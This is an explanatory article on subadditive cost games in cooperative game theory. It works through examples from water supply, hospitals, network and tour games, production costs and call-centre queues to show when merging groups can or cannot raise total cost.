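# Subadditive cost games: when merging groups cannot raise total cost

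## Cost games and what it means to merge two groups

A cost game models several parties who need a service and can obtain it separately or together. It consists of the set of parties and the least total cost of serving each group of them on its own. The game is subadditive when merging any two groups with no member in common never raises their total cost. Cost games belong to cooperative game theory, which studies players who can sign binding agreements. Researchers have applied them to water supply, dams, airports, road maintenance and the internal accounts of firms. Economists use the same condition to define a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply at no greater cost than several.

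Borm, Hamers and Hendrickx (2001) point out in *Operations Research Games* that parties who consider joining face two problems. They have to find the cheapest way to do the work together and then divide the cost. Subadditivity concerns the first problem: it means that working together never costs the parties more than the sum of their separate costs. It doesn't determine how much each should pay.

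### Two cost tables

Three towns each need to treat their sewage. A treatment plant costs 12 (in millions) and can serve all three. The pipe connecting a town to the plant costs 2 for town 1, 3 for town 2 and 4 for town 3. A town that acts alone must buy a plant and its own pipe, so the three towns would pay 14, 15 and 16 separately. Towns 1 and 2 together need one plant and two pipes, which cost 17. This is example A.

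The towns are the players of the game. A coalition is any group of players that acts together, including a single town. The group of all the players is the grand coalition, written N. For every coalition S, c(S) is the least total cost of serving S. It is also called the stand-alone cost of S, because it is what S would pay if it left the others and served itself. We set the cost of the empty group to 0 by convention, because the rule "one plant plus the pipes" would otherwise give it a cost of 12 for a plant that serves nobody.

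Example B comes from *Bounds on the Cost of Stabilizing a Cooperative Game* (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2018). Three hospitals in one city plan to buy X-ray equipment. A standard machine costs 5 million dollars and can serve up to two hospitals. A more advanced machine costs 9 million and can serve all three. Serving one or two hospitals therefore costs 5 million, and serving all three costs 9 million, because two standard machines would cost 10 million.

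| Coalition | Example A: towns | Example B: hospitals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {1} | 12 + 2 = 14 | 5 |
| {2} | 12 + 3 = 15 | 5 |
| {3} | 12 + 4 = 16 | 5 |
| {1, 2} | 12 + 2 + 3 = 17 | 5 |
| {1, 3} | 12 + 2 + 4 = 18 | 5 |
| {2, 3} | 12 + 3 + 4 = 19 | 5 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 12 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 21 | 9 |

Because c(S) is defined as the least cost of serving the coalition S, its members need not share a facility. *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development* (Young, Okada and Hashimoto, 1982) gives an example with three hypothetical municipalities that need a water supply. Alone, they would pay 6.5, 4.2 and 1.5 million dollars a year. The second can share a facility with the first for 10.3 million or with the third for 5.3 million, and a facility for all three costs 10.6 million. The first and third are too far apart to gain anything from a joint facility, so the cheapest way to serve that pair is to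 build two separate ones, for a total of 8.0 million.

### Cost shares that hold a group together

When all three towns join, they must divide a total cost of 21. If they split the cost of the plant equally and each town pays for its own pipe, their shares are 6, 7 and 8. No town would pay less alone, since the lowest stand-alone cost is 14. Neither would any pair, since towns 1 and 2 together pay 13 against a stand-alone cost of 17, towns 1 and 3 pay 14 against 18, and towns 2 and 3 pay 15 against 19. Cost shares are stable when no coalition would pay less by leaving. The core is the set of all cost shares that add up to c(N) and charge no coalition more than its stand-alone cost.

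Shares of 2, 2 and 17 also add up to 21, but they lie outside the core, because town 3 would leave and build a plant and a pipe for 16. The core can contain many divisions, one or none. The grand coalition is stable when the core contains at least one division, as it does in example A.

### The inequality, checked on both tables

In symbols, a cost game is subadditive when

c(S ∪ T) ≤ c(S) + c(T)

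for every two coalitions S and T that have no member in common. Here S ∪ T is the coalition of everyone who belongs to S or to T. With three players there are only six mergers to check. Three of them join two single players, and the other three join a pair with the player it left out.

| Merger | Towns: apart → together | Saving | Hospitals: apart → together | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
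| {1} with {2} | 29 → 17 | 12 | 10 → 5 | 5 |
| {1} with {3} | 30 → 18 | 12 | 10 → 5 | 5 |
| {2} with {3} | 31 → 19 | 12 | 10 → 5 | 5 |
| {1, 2} with {3} | 33 → 21 | 12 | 10 → 9 | 1 |
| {1, 3} with {2} | 33 → 21 | 12 | 10 → 9 | 1 |
| {2, 3} with {1} | 33 → 21 | 12 | 10 → 9 | 1 |

Both games pass every check, so both are subadditive.

The saving is 12 in every row for the towns because merging two groups replaces two plants with one. The pipes do not change, because each town needs its own pipe whatever the others do. The saving is therefore the same whichever towns merge and however many have merged already.

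In the hospital example, the first merger saves more than the second. When two single hospitals merge, they need one standard machine instead of two, which saves 5 million. When the third hospital joins them, one advanced machine replaces two standard ones, which saves only 1 million. Subadditivity allows this because it requires only that no merger raise total cost.

The inequality allows the bill to rise as the group grows. When town 3 joins towns 1 and 2, the joint bill rises from 17 to 21, which is still less than the 33 that the two groups would spend apart. The inequality also allows ties. In the water example, the two outer municipalities pay a total of 8.0 million whether or not they form a coalition.

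Several authors treat subadditivity as part of what c means. Tijs and Driessen (1986), in *Game Theory and Cost Allocation Problems*, derive it directly from interpreting c(S) as a minimal cost. Young and colleagues explain that it holds because the ways of serving S and T together include serving each separately. This argument assumes that the merged group can still be served separately and that the cost table records the cheapest option.

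### Why the two groups must not overlap

S and T must share no member, because "staying apart" has no clear meaning for two groups that have a town in common. In example A, the stand-alone costs of {1, 2} and {2, 3} add up to 17 + 19 = 36, but no one could ever be charged that total. Town 2 would have to belong to both groups at once, and the sum counts its pipe twice.

In many cost games, subadditivity also holds for groups that overlap. It does in example A, where 21 is less than 36, and in example B, where 9 is less than 10. It also does in every subadditive game that is monotone, meaning that an extra player never lowers a coalition's cost. If we remove from T the members it shares with S, what remains costs no more than T did and no longer overlaps with S, so ordinary subadditivity applies.

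When extra players can lower the cost, the overlapping version can fail. Suppose town 2 owns a spring that costs 1 to run and has spare water for one neighbour at no extra charge. Towns 1 and 3 would each pay 5 for water on their own. Then {1, 2} and {2, 3} each cost 1, but all three towns together cost 6, because the spring can supply only one of the neighbours. This game passes all six checks for separate groups. However, the costs of the two overlapping pairs add up to 2, which is less than the union's cost of 6, because the sum counts the same spare water twice.

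### Counting costs and counting gains

Much of the literature states the property the other way round, in terms of gains, and the two versions have separate histories. The mathematician John von Neumann had sketched a theory of coalitions in 1928. With the economist Oskar Morgenstern he developed it in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the book which, according to Forgó (2004), in *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory*, set up the model of cooperative games that theorists have mostly used since. In that model every coalition S has a value v(S), the amount its members can secure by acting together. A game of gains is superadditive when

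v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T)

for every two coalitions with no common member. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had little need to assume this. They worked with games in which a coalition and its opponents always divide a fixed total, and they took v(S) to be what S could guarantee itself against everyone else. Two separate coalitions that join can each carry on with the plan that guaranteed its own value, so together they can secure at least the sum.

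Cost games grew out of the problem of dividing the joint costs of public works. In the 1930s the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US federal agency, built a system of dams on the Tennessee River, and its engineers and economists had to apportion the cost among the purposes that the dams served. Tijs and Driessen describe several of their methods. Each method first charged every purpose its separable cost, the amount that including it added to the total, and then divided the remainder by some rule, for instance equally. Young and colleagues credit Joseph Ransmeier's 1942 study of these projects with the principle that no participant or group of participants should pay more than its alternative cost. This condition defines the core, which game theorists named about a decade later.

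The same problem arises inside a single firm. Lemaire's *An Application of Game Theory* treats an insurance company's operating costs as a game whose players are the company's lines of business. The players in a cost game need not be people or organisations, as long as someone can work out what it would cost to serve each group of them separately.

The bridge between the two traditions is the savings game. Boyer, Moreaux and Truchon (2002) define a cost game as a cooperative game in which the gain is the reduction in spending that coordination makes possible. For a coalition S, that reduction is the sum of what its members would pay singly, minus what they pay together:

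v(S) = (sum of c({i}) over the members i of S) − c(S)

Now take two coalitions S and T with no common member. The individual costs of the members of S ∪ T are those of S and those of T put together, so when one subtracts v(S) and v(T) from v(S ∪ T) they cancel, and what remains is

v(S ∪ T) − v(S) − v(T) = c(S) + c(T) − c(S ∪ T).

The left side is never negative exactly when the savings game is superadditive, and the right side is never negative exactly when the cost game is subadditive, so merging cannot lower gains exactly when it cannot raise cost. The cancellation again requires that S and T have no members in common, since a shared member's individual cost would appear twice in v(S) + v(T) and only once in v(S ∪ T).

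The translation also works for cost shares. Young and colleagues write a player's share as its individual cost minus its portion of the savings. The shares are in the core of the cost game exactly when the corresponding portions are in the core of the savings game, which means that every coalition receives at least its value. In example A, the shares 6, 7 and 8 correspond to savings of 8 for each town.

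Merging two groups never hurts in a subadditive cost game, but it never helps in a subadditive game of gains, because a smaller total is better for costs and worse for gains. Readers who see the term therefore need to know whether the numbers are costs or gains.

In example A a single town saves nothing, a pair saves 12, and all three save 45 − 21 = 24. The saving v(S) is 12 times the number of plants that the coalition avoids building. It doesn't depend on the price of the pipes, which cancels in the subtraction.

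*Cooperative Games* (Strass, 2026) gives the hospitals' savings as 0 for one hospital, 5 million for two and 6 million for three. This game is superadditive, since 5 + 0 is less than 6. The ban on overlapping groups matters here because the savings of the pairs {1, 2} and {2, 3} add up to 10 million, more than the whole city can save. Any two hospitals can secure 5 of the 6 million without the third, so no division of the 9 million bill is stable, even though every merger in the table saves money.

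## Showing that a merger cannot raise cost

Checking every merger was easy for the towns and the hospitals because three players have only six possible mergers, but ten players have 28,501. A full check also requires the least cost of serving every coalition, and finding even one of these costs can be a hard planning problem. For many cost games, one can avoid the full check by showing that a merged group could still use the plans its two parts would have used separately.

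### Combining two plans

A plan is a complete way of serving a coalition. In example A, a plan lists the plants to build and the pipes to lay. Every plan has a cost, and c(S) is the cost of the cheapest plan that serves S. To show that merging S and T, two coalitions with no common member, cannot raise total cost:

1. Take a cheapest plan for S and a cheapest plan for T. Together they cost c(S) + c(T).
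2. Combine them into a single plan that serves everyone in S ∪ T.
3. Check that the combined plan costs no more than c(S) + c(T).

The cheapest plan for the merged group costs at most as much as the combined plan, so it costs at most c(S) + c(T). Therefore, a cost game is subadditive if these conditions hold for every two coalitions S and T with no common member.

- The plans fit together. Carrying out a cheapest plan for S and a cheapest plan for T, with adjustments if necessary, serves everyone in S ∪ T.
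- Costs at most add. The combined plan costs no more than the two plans did separately.
- Nobody forces the merged group to give up the old plans. No law, contract or supplier denies S ∪ T an option that S and T had on their own.

If p is a cheapest plan for S, q a cheapest plan for T and r the combined plan, the proof is one line:

c(S ∪ T) ≤ cost of r ≤ cost of p + cost of q = c(S) + c(T).

If p and q are cheapest plans for the two separate groups and r is the plan that combines them, the merged group can choose r, so its cheapest plan costs no more than r. By the condition that costs at most add, r costs no more than p and q together. Since p and q are cheapest plans, their combined cost is the total for the two groups before the merger.

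When towns 1 and 2 merge with town 3 in example A, the combined plan has two plants and three pipes and costs 33. One plant could serve everyone for 21, but the combined plan is enough to show that the merger cannot raise total cost. The proof never requires the best plan for the merged group, which is very useful in games where that plan is hard to find.

The condition about giving up old plans is easy to overlook because it has nothing to do with engineering. Suppose a law requires any utility with more than 10,000 customers to use a more expensive type of plant. Two towns with 6,000 customers each could run their own cheap plants. After a merger they would still be physically able to keep running both, but the law would forbid it.

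The argument extends to any number of separate groups, since they can merge one at a time. It also shows that merging cannot lower total gains. Borm and colleagues apply it to firms that pool their raw materials, since the firms could still make whatever they made alone. In their example, each unit of the first product sells for 6 and uses 2 units of material X and 1 of material Y. Each unit of the second sells for 8 and uses 1 unit of X and 4 of Y. A firm with 28 units of each material can earn 104, while a firm with 42 units of X and no Y can make nothing. If the two firms pool their materials, they can still earn 104 by keeping to their old plans, but they can earn 168 by making 28 units of the first product.

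The method also works when demand is uncertain. In *Sharing Storage in a Smart Grid* (2017), electricity users decide how much storage capacity to buy before they know their consumption. The proof gives the merged group the sum of the two groups' capacities. Whatever the consumption turns out to be, the merged group then pays no more than the two groups would have paid separately, so its average cost is no higher. Choosing the best capacity for the merged group cannot raise that average.

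### Shared facilities

Suppose the players can open facilities at several sites. Each site has an opening cost, and each connection has a cost that depends on the player and the site. A plan for a coalition is a choice of sites to open and an assignment of each player in the coalition to one of them.

To combine a plan for S with a plan for T, the merged group opens every site that appears in either plan and leaves each player connected where it was. The connection costs stay the same, but the group opens each shared site only once. The saving c(S) + c(T) − c(S ∪ T) is therefore at least the opening cost of the shared sites.

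In Example A, the only kind of site is a plant that costs 12, and every merger saves exactly 12. The saving can also be larger than the duplicated cost. Suppose there are two towns, each nearer to a different one of two sites. Each site costs 6 to open, and a town can connect to its nearer site for 1 or to the other for 3. Alone, each town opens its nearer site and pays 7. Combining these plans saves nothing because they have no site in common, but if the towns open only one site, they pay 6 + 1 + 3 = 10 instead of 14.

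This argument assumes that a site has room for both groups. Three hospitals need more than one standard machine, but they can keep the two that a pair and a single hospital would have bought separately, so merging does not raise the total cost.

When the players use a network that already exists, they have nothing to re-plan, so a merger saves exactly the cost of the parts that both groups use. Borm and colleagues describe homes that share the upkeep of the roads to a community centre. The road from the centre to home 1 costs 12 to maintain. From home 1, one branch leads to home 2 and costs 5, and another leads to home 3 for 6 and on to home 4 for a further 3. Home 2 would pay 17 alone and home 4 would pay 21, a total of 38. Together they pay 26, which is 12 less, because they both use the road from the centre to home 1.

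The same is true of airlines that share a runway. A group needs a runway long enough for its most demanding aircraft, and its other aircraft can use it too. When two groups merge, they need only the longer of their two runways and save the whole cost of the shorter one.

### Networks built from a common source

In a minimum-cost spanning-tree game, the players are villages that need a connection to a common source, such as a power station. Each village can connect directly or through other villages in its coalition, and every possible link has a cost. The cheapest network needs no loops, because removing a link from a loop leaves everyone connected and cannot raise the cost. A network that connects all its points without loops is called a spanning tree, and c(S) is the cost of the cheapest one that joins the villages of S to the source.

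A cheapest tree for S and a cheapest tree for T have only the source in common. Together they connect every village in S ∪ T to the source, and they contain no loop, because a loop that ran through both trees would have to pass through the source twice. The combined network is therefore a tree that costs c(S) + c(T), so the cheapest tree for the merged group costs no more than that. This proof makes no assumption about the prices of the links, so it holds even when a direct link between two villages costs more than a detour through a third.

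Borm and colleagues give an example with three villages. A direct link to the source costs 10 for villages 1 and 3 and 12 for village 2. A link between villages 1 and 2 costs 6, between 2 and 3 costs 5, and between 1 and 3 costs 8. These prices determine the cost of every coalition.

| Merger | Two trees joined at the source | Cheapest tree for the merged group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {1} with {2} | 10 + 12 = 22 | 16 |
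| {1} with {3} | 10 + 10 = 20 | 18 |
| {2} with {3} | 12 + 10 = 22 | 15 |
| {1, 2} with {3} | 16 + 10 = 26 | 21 |
| {1, 3} with {2} | 18 + 12 = 30 | 21 |
| {2, 3} with {1} | 15 + 10 = 25 | 21 |

When {1, 2} merges with {3}, the joined trees contain village 3's link to the source, which costs 10. The merged group can replace it with the link between villages 2 and 3, which costs 5, so the total falls from 26 to 21.

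The example also shows that a newcomer can add more to the cost of a group than to the cost of a smaller group within it. Village 1 adds 16 − 12 = 4 when it joins village 2, but 21 − 15 = 6 when it joins villages 2 and 3. A cost game in which this never happens is called concave, or submodular. Concavity is stronger than subadditivity, and Zou, Uetz and colleagues (2023) note in *Algorithmic Solutions for Maximizing Shareable Costs* that spanning-tree games generally lack it.

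### Delivery tours

*Approximate Stability of Subadditive Games and Traveling Salesman Games* (Besson Niebles, Bouveret and colleagues, 2025) studies an association of farmers who share one vehicle to collect their produce and take it to a client. The players are the farms, and c(S) is the cost of the shortest round trip that starts and ends at the client and visits every farm in S once. Operations researchers call this a travelling-salesman game and call the client's location the depot.

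If the vehicle drives the best tour for S and then the best tour for T, it visits every farm and covers a distance of c(S) + c(T), but it passes through the depot in the middle. To make this a single tour, it can instead go straight from the last farm of the S tour to the first farm of the T tour. This direct leg is no longer than the two legs through the depot that it replaces, provided that distances satisfy the triangle inequality, which says that going directly between two places is never longer than going through a third. The new tour therefore costs at most c(S) + c(T).

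Suppose that farm 1 is 5 km from the client, farm 2 is 4 km from the client, and the farms are 3 km apart. The separate tours are 10 km and 8 km long, for a total of 18 km. The shortcut from farm 1 to farm 2 replaces 5 + 4 km with 3 km, which leaves a tour of 12 km. Since the shortcut depends only on distances in the direction of travel, the proof still holds if one-way streets make a trip longer one way than the other.

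If the direct road between the farms were 20 km long, a vehicle that had to visit both in a single tour would drive 5 + 20 + 4 = 29 km, more than the 18 km of two separate trips. The merged group cannot use the two old tours because the vehicle may not return to the depot halfway. Caprara and Letchford (2010), in *New techniques for cost sharing in combinatorial optimization games*, find that travelling-salesman games are not subadditive in general, but that they are when the triangle inequality holds.

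In the vehicle-routing game, a coalition may use several round trips, each carrying a limited load. This game is subadditive even without the triangle inequality, because the merged group can make all the trips that the two groups would have made separately, with the same loads. The load limit doesn't prevent this as long as the number of trips is unlimited.

### Covering a total demand

Many planning problems have a common form. The coalition chooses how much to buy of each of several options, such as machines or pumping hours, and the purchases must cover its members' total needs. In symbols,

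c(S) = min p·x subject to Ax ≥ b(S) and x ≥ 0.

Here x lists the quantity bought of each option, p lists the price per unit of each option, and p·x is the total bill. The table A lists how much of each need one unit of each option covers, and b(S) is the sum of the needs of the members of S.

Let x be a cheapest purchase for S and y a cheapest purchase for T. Then A(x + y) = Ax + Ay ≥ b(S) + b(T) = b(S ∪ T), where the last equality holds because S and T have no common member. Buying x + y therefore covers the merged group. This purchase costs p·x + p·y = c(S) + c(T), so the cheapest purchase for the merged group costs no more than c(S) + c(T).

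The proof holds whether or not the quantities have to be whole numbers. If x and y consist of whole numbers, so does x + y, and if fractions are allowed, x + y is allowed too. In Example B, let s be the number of standard machines and a the number of advanced ones. A group of n hospitals minimises 5s + 9a subject to 2s + 3a ≥ n. With whole machines, the costs are 5, 5 and 9 for one, two and three hospitals, as in the original table. If the hospitals could rent any fraction of a machine at a proportional price, they would use only standard machines, at 2.5 per hospital, and the costs would be 2.5, 5 and 7.5. Both games are subadditive. The whole-number requirement does affect stability, since shares of 2.5 each are stable in the fractional game but the original game has no stable shares.

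Caprara and Letchford prove a more general version for whole-number problems. They add a fixed vector d to the constraint, Ax ≥ b(S) + d, which is the same for every coalition, and the proof still works if no entry of d is negative. For example, d might be an emergency reserve that every group has to keep. Two separate groups keep two reserves, so their combined purchase contains one more reserve than the merged group needs.

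A fixed capacity limit has the opposite effect. The limit x ≤ u is the same as −x ≥ −u, so it puts a negative number into d. Two purchases x and y can each respect the limit while x + y exceeds it. Suppose that a well supplies up to 10 units of water at a price of 1 per unit, and that any further water comes by tanker at 4 per unit. Two towns need 8 units each. If each town can count on the whole well when it acts alone, its stand-alone cost is 8. Combining their plans would draw 16 units from the well, which exceeds its limit. Together the towns can take only 10 units from the well and have to buy 6 from the tanker, so they pay 10 + 24 = 34, more than twice their combined stand-alone cost of 16.

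If each town instead owns a well with a limit of 10 units, the merged group can draw 20. The combined plan stays within that limit, and the towns pay 16 in total, the same as they paid separately. In general, the proof still works with a capacity limit if the merged group's limit is at least the sum of the two groups' limits.

One special case of a fixed limit is when a coalition can choose each option only once, so that every entry of x is 0 or 1. Adding two such plans may then select the same option twice. In a set-covering game, the merged group can simply drop the duplicate. Each option serves a particular set of players, such as the riders along a car route, and a coalition needs options that together serve all its members. If both groups chose the same route, the merged group selects it once, which saves the price of the second copy and still gives everyone a ride. *Cost Allocation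 for Set Covering* (2024) relies on the subadditivity of such games, and *Fair cost allocation for ridesharing services* (2019) proves it for riders who share cars. The ridesharing paper also proves that the game is monotone, meaning that a group costs no more to serve than any larger group containing it. The smaller group can keep the routes that carry at least one of its members and drop the rest. The inequality therefore also holds for overlapping groups of riders.

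The remedy works because a route has to be bought only once to serve all its riders. It would not help the two towns with the single well, because the well's 10 units cannot fully meet both towns' demands.

Merging can also raise cost when unit prices rise with the quantity bought, because the merged group may pay more for x + y than the two groups paid separately for x and y. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Full characterization of core for nonlinear optimization games*, raise both difficulties for games of gains. They observe that an earlier proof of superadditivity for a broad class of such games is valid for linear problems whose quantities can be any whole numbers, but not for nonlinear problems or for linear ones whose quantities can only be 0 or 1. It is still unknown which games in their own nonlinear class are superadditive.

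### When cost depends only on total output

Sometimes a group's cost depends only on how much it needs in total. Let C(q) be the least cost of producing q units, with C(0) = 0. If player i needs q_i units, then c(S) = C(∑_{i∈S} q_i). In this case one can often tell from the average cost, C(q)/q, whether a merger can raise cost.

If average cost never rises as output grows, the game is subadditive. Let two groups need a and b units. Since a is smaller than a + b, the average cost at a is at least as high as at a + b, and the same is true of b. Therefore

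C(a) = a × C(a)/a ≥ a × C(a + b)/(a + b),

C(b) = b × C(b)/b ≥ b × C(a + b)/(a + b).

Adding the two lines gives C(a) + C(b) ≥ C(a + b). The average cost only has to be non-increasing up to the total output that all the players need.

A firm has economies of scale when its average cost falls as its output grows. The standard case is a fixed cost F plus a constant cost per unit. With F = 12 and a unit cost of 2, 1 unit costs 14, 3 units cost 18, and 4 units cost 20, so the average falls from 14 to 6 to 5. Merging a group that needs 1 unit with a group that needs 3 saves 14 + 18 − 20 = 12, because they pay the fixed cost once instead of twice.

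In this example the marginal cost, the cost of one more unit, is always 2. Joskow (2007) notes in *Regulation of Natural Monopoly* that some definitions of natural monopoly wrongly require marginal cost to fall. Average cost can fall even when marginal cost does not.

The converse of the theorem fails, because a game can be subadditive even though average cost rises somewhere. In example B, the average cost per hospital is 5 for one hospital, 2.5 for two and 3 for three. Every merger still saves money, even though the average rises from two hospitals to three, because the merged cost is compared with both groups' separate costs and the single hospital's separate cost is high.

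Joskow gives an example with continuous output, C(q) = 1 + q² for any positive q. The average cost is q + 1/q, which falls until q = 1 and then rises. If one group needs a units and another needs b, their separate costs add up to 2 + a² + b² and their joint cost is 1 + (a + b)², so merging saves 1 − 2ab. For a total output of q, the saving is smallest when the groups are equal in size, where it is 1 − q²/2. No split is cheaper than joint production as long as q is at most √2. Between 1 and √2 the average cost is already rising, but the fixed cost of a second producer is still larger than the extra cost of producing everything in one place. At q = 2, one producer pays 5, while two producers who make one unit each pay 4 in total.

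### Several products

With more than one product, a merger can bring together two groups that need the same product, two groups that need different products, or some mixture. Economies of scale concern the first kind of merger. The second kind requires another idea. Joskow defines economies of scope as the property that making two products together costs less than making them separately:

C(q1, q2) < C(q1, 0) + C(0, q2).

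Suppose that digging a trench costs 10, laying an electricity cable in it costs 3 and laying a fibre cable in it costs 2. One company that lays both cables in one trench pays 15, while two companies that dig separate trenches pay 13 + 12 = 25. As in the facility games, the merger saves the cost of the second trench.

Subadditivity requires economies of scope, with ties allowed, because the inequality must also hold when a group that needs only the first product merges with a group that needs only the second. If each player needs a different product, every merger combines different products, so subadditivity is equivalent to economies of scope in this sense for every merger.

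Economies of scale in each product alone do not guarantee this. Joskow shows it with the cost function

C(q1, q2) = q1 + q2 + (q1 q2)^(1/3).

Producing one unit of each product costs 3, and producing 8 units of each costs 8 + 8 + 4 = 20. Eight times the output costs less than eight times as much, so the firm has economies of scale when it expands both products together. It also has them when it expands one product and holds the other fixed, as measured by average incremental cost, which is the amount a product adds to total cost divided by the quantity of that product. If the firm already makes 1 unit of the second product, adding 1 unit of the first costs 2, and adding 8 units costs 10, or 1.25 each. However, making one unit of each product in separate firms costs only 1 + 1 = 2, against 3 in a single firm. At every positive pair of outputs, merging two single-product firms raises cost by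 (q1 q2)^(1/3).

A firm that could run the two products as separate businesses would avoid this extra cost. A cost function like Joskow's can therefore describe only a firm that cannot separate them, perhaps because both products have to pass through the same workshop. In terms of the theorem, the merged group can no longer use the plans that its parts had before the merger.

Economies of scope are not enough on their own either. Sharkey (2018), in *Subaddivity*, considers the cost function

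C(x1, x2) = 1 + (x1 + x2)² + √(x1 x2).

Making the two products separately costs 2 + x1² + x2², and joint production is at least as cheap whenever x1 x2 is at most 1/4. Sharkey adds that the function is subadditive when x1 + x2 is also at most 2, but that range is too wide. For example, if x1 = 1.9 and x2 = 0.1, then x1 x2 is 0.19, so joint production is cheaper than giving each product its own firm. One firm that makes everything has a cost of about 5.44, but two firms that each make half of both products cost about 2.22 apiece, or 4.44 in total. The squared term is so large here that a second firm is worth its extra cost, and it is better to divide the work by quantity than by product.

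Subadditivity follows if there are economies of scope and each product's average incremental cost never rises as its output grows, whatever the quantity of the other product. Joskow lists these two conditions as sufficient. To see why, suppose two firms, A and B, divide the total output in any way.

The proof starts with the first product. If both firms make some of it, all of its production moves to the firm with the lower average incremental cost for it. That firm's average incremental cost does not rise as its output grows, so it can make its old units and the new ones at or below its old average. The other firm saves its higher average on every unit it gives up, so total cost does not rise.

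Now only one firm, A, makes the first product. If both firms make the second product, we can again move all of it to the firm with the lower average incremental cost without raising the total cost. If the second product ends up with A, then A makes everything. If it ends up with the other firm, B, then each firm makes one product, and economies of scope mean that a single firm could make both for less. In either case, one firm can produce the total for no more than the original two firms spent.

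The trench meets both conditions, even if each cable also has a constant running cost per customer. Adding customers spreads the fixed cost of a cable, and of the trench if nobody has dug it yet, over more people, and the two cables can share the trench. Any two groups of customers on that street can therefore merge without raising the total cost, whether they need electricity, fibre or both.

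## Finding where merging does raise cost

In *Anytime Coalition Structure Generation with Worst Case Guarantees*, Sandholm, Larson and colleagues (1998) study how software agents that act for companies or individuals should form groups. They don't accept the classical argument for treating almost all games as superadditive, which makes subadditivity look trivial. According to that argument, no merger can raise total cost, because two groups can always sign a merger agreement, leave both of their old plans running and pay what they paid before.

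The argument for subadditivity is sound wherever the merged group can carry on as before. But merging groups often close one of their plants, put their customers in one queue or start negotiating everything jointly. Then c(S ∪ T) is the cost of that particular way of acting together, and it can exceed c(S) + c(T). Whether a merger can raise cost depends on whether the old plans remain available, whether they can run side by side, and whether acting together brings costs of its own.

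### When the merged group must pool

Suppose a plant producing q units costs 10 + q², and a law allows each group only one plant. Two groups that need a and b units pay 20 + a² + b² separately and 10 + (a + b)² together. As with Joskow's cost function, merging saves one fixed cost, here 10, but adds 2ab, so it raises the total when ab is more than 5.

If each group needs 2 units, merging lowers the total cost from 28 to 26. If each needs 3, merging raises it from 38 to 46. The effect depends on how demand is split as well as on total output, since groups that need 1 and 5 units also produce 6 between them, but their total cost is 46 whether or not they merge. The increase for the two groups that need 3 units each comes entirely from the law that bars a merged group from keeping both plants. Without it, they could merge and still pay 38.

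*Cohesive efficiency in TU-games* (Béal, Casajus and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with three players who need 1, 2 and 3 units. A plant produces q units at a cost of 3q²/20 + 2q + 2, and every coalition uses a single plant.

| Merger | Apart | Together | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {1} with {2} | 10.75 | 9.35 | 1.40 |
| {1} with {3} | 13.50 | 12.40 | 1.10 |
| {2} with {3} | 15.95 | 15.75 | 0.20 |
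| {2, 3} with {1} | 19.90 | 19.40 | 0.50 |
| {1, 3} with {2} | 19.00 | 19.40 | −0.40 |
| {1, 2} with {3} | 18.70 | 19.40 | −0.70 |

Comparing the grand coalition only with players who all act alone can miss a failure of subadditivity. A single plant for all three players costs 19.40, which is less than the 20.10 for three separate plants. But the cheapest arrangement costs 18.70, with players 1 and 2 sharing a plant and player 3 running another, so merging those two groups raises the total cost by 0.70.

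### One queue for short and long jobs

Forced pooling can also raise cost in queues, though less obviously. Combining two queues usually shortens the wait because no server sits idle while a customer waits in the other line. Smith and Whitt (1981), in *Resource Sharing For Efficiency in Traffic Systems*, proved that pooling helps in the simplest models of telephone traffic, both when a busy system turns calls away and when calls wait. Their proof assumes that service times have the same distribution in both systems. Without that condition, pooling can lengthen the average wait because a few long calls can delay many short ones.

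*To Pool or Not to Pool in Call Centers* (van Dijk and van der Sluis, 2008) gives a numerical example of the effect. One agent takes 50 calls an hour that last 1 minute each, and another takes 5 calls an hour that last 10 minutes each. Both agents are busy 83% of the time. With separate queues, short calls wait 2.50 minutes on average and long calls wait 25 minutes. If both agents serve a single queue, the average wait is 6.15 minutes for both types of call.

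In this cost game, the players are the two types of call, and the cost is the total minutes that callers wait in an hour. Each type alone costs 125, because 50 × 2.50 and 5 × 25 are both 125. Together they cost 55 × 6.15, or about 338, so the merger adds about 88 minutes of waiting an hour. Callers with long calls wait much less after the merger, but there are only five of them an hour.

For two agents with equal workloads and calls of fixed length, van Dijk and van der Sluis estimate the average wait after pooling, divided by the average wait before, as

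(k + 1)²/(4k) × ρ/(1 + ρ).

Here k is the length of a long call divided by the length of a short one, and ρ is the share of time an agent is busy. The factor ρ/(1 + ρ) is always below one half and reflects the gain from keeping both agents busy. The factor (k + 1)²/(4k) reflects the harm from mixing long and short calls, and is 1 when all calls are equally long and about 3 when k is 10. At a load of 83% the product is about 1.4, close to the simulated result. By this estimate, pooling always shortens the average wait when k is at most 5, but it is sure to shorten the wait for short calls only when k is at most 3.

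Other researchers have found similar limits. *Sharing Servers in Non-Markovian Queueing Systems with Delay Objectives* (1988) measures efficiency by the number of servers needed to meet a delay target, and finds that one team should serve several queues if their service times are not too different. Mandelbaum and Reiman (1998), in *On Pooling in Queueing Networks*, merge several specialised servers into one that works at their combined speed. This always helps in light traffic, when customers seldom wait and get faster service. In heavy traffic it can help or hurt. The harm has no upper limit, and pooling only part of a network can make the queues in a stable system keep growing. Hospitals face the same choice, and *One at a Time?* (2026) cites research in which a separate fast track in an emergency department shortened the time patients with minor complaints waited to be seen.

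A merged call centre can keep separate queues and let an agent take the other type of call only in certain circumstances, for instance when nobody is waiting in the agent's own line. Van Dijk and van der Sluis find that simple rules of this kind can beat both full separation and full pooling. If the centre can choose its own rule, merging cannot lengthen the average wait, because the centre can always choose to keep the two lines apart.

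### Plans that cannot run together

Merging two delivery trips into one tour can increase the total distance when a rule forbids the vehicle to return to the depot between customers. If two customers each live 1 km from the depot and the road between them is 10 km long, two separate trips cover 4 km in total and a single tour covers 12 km.

If the rule is only a convention of the model, replacing each distance with the length of the shortest route removes the failure. The distance between the customers becomes 2 km, by way of the depot, and the joint tour is 4 km long. This correction is right only if the lorry may pass the depot any number of times, so it does not apply to a lorry whose permit allows a single departure a day.

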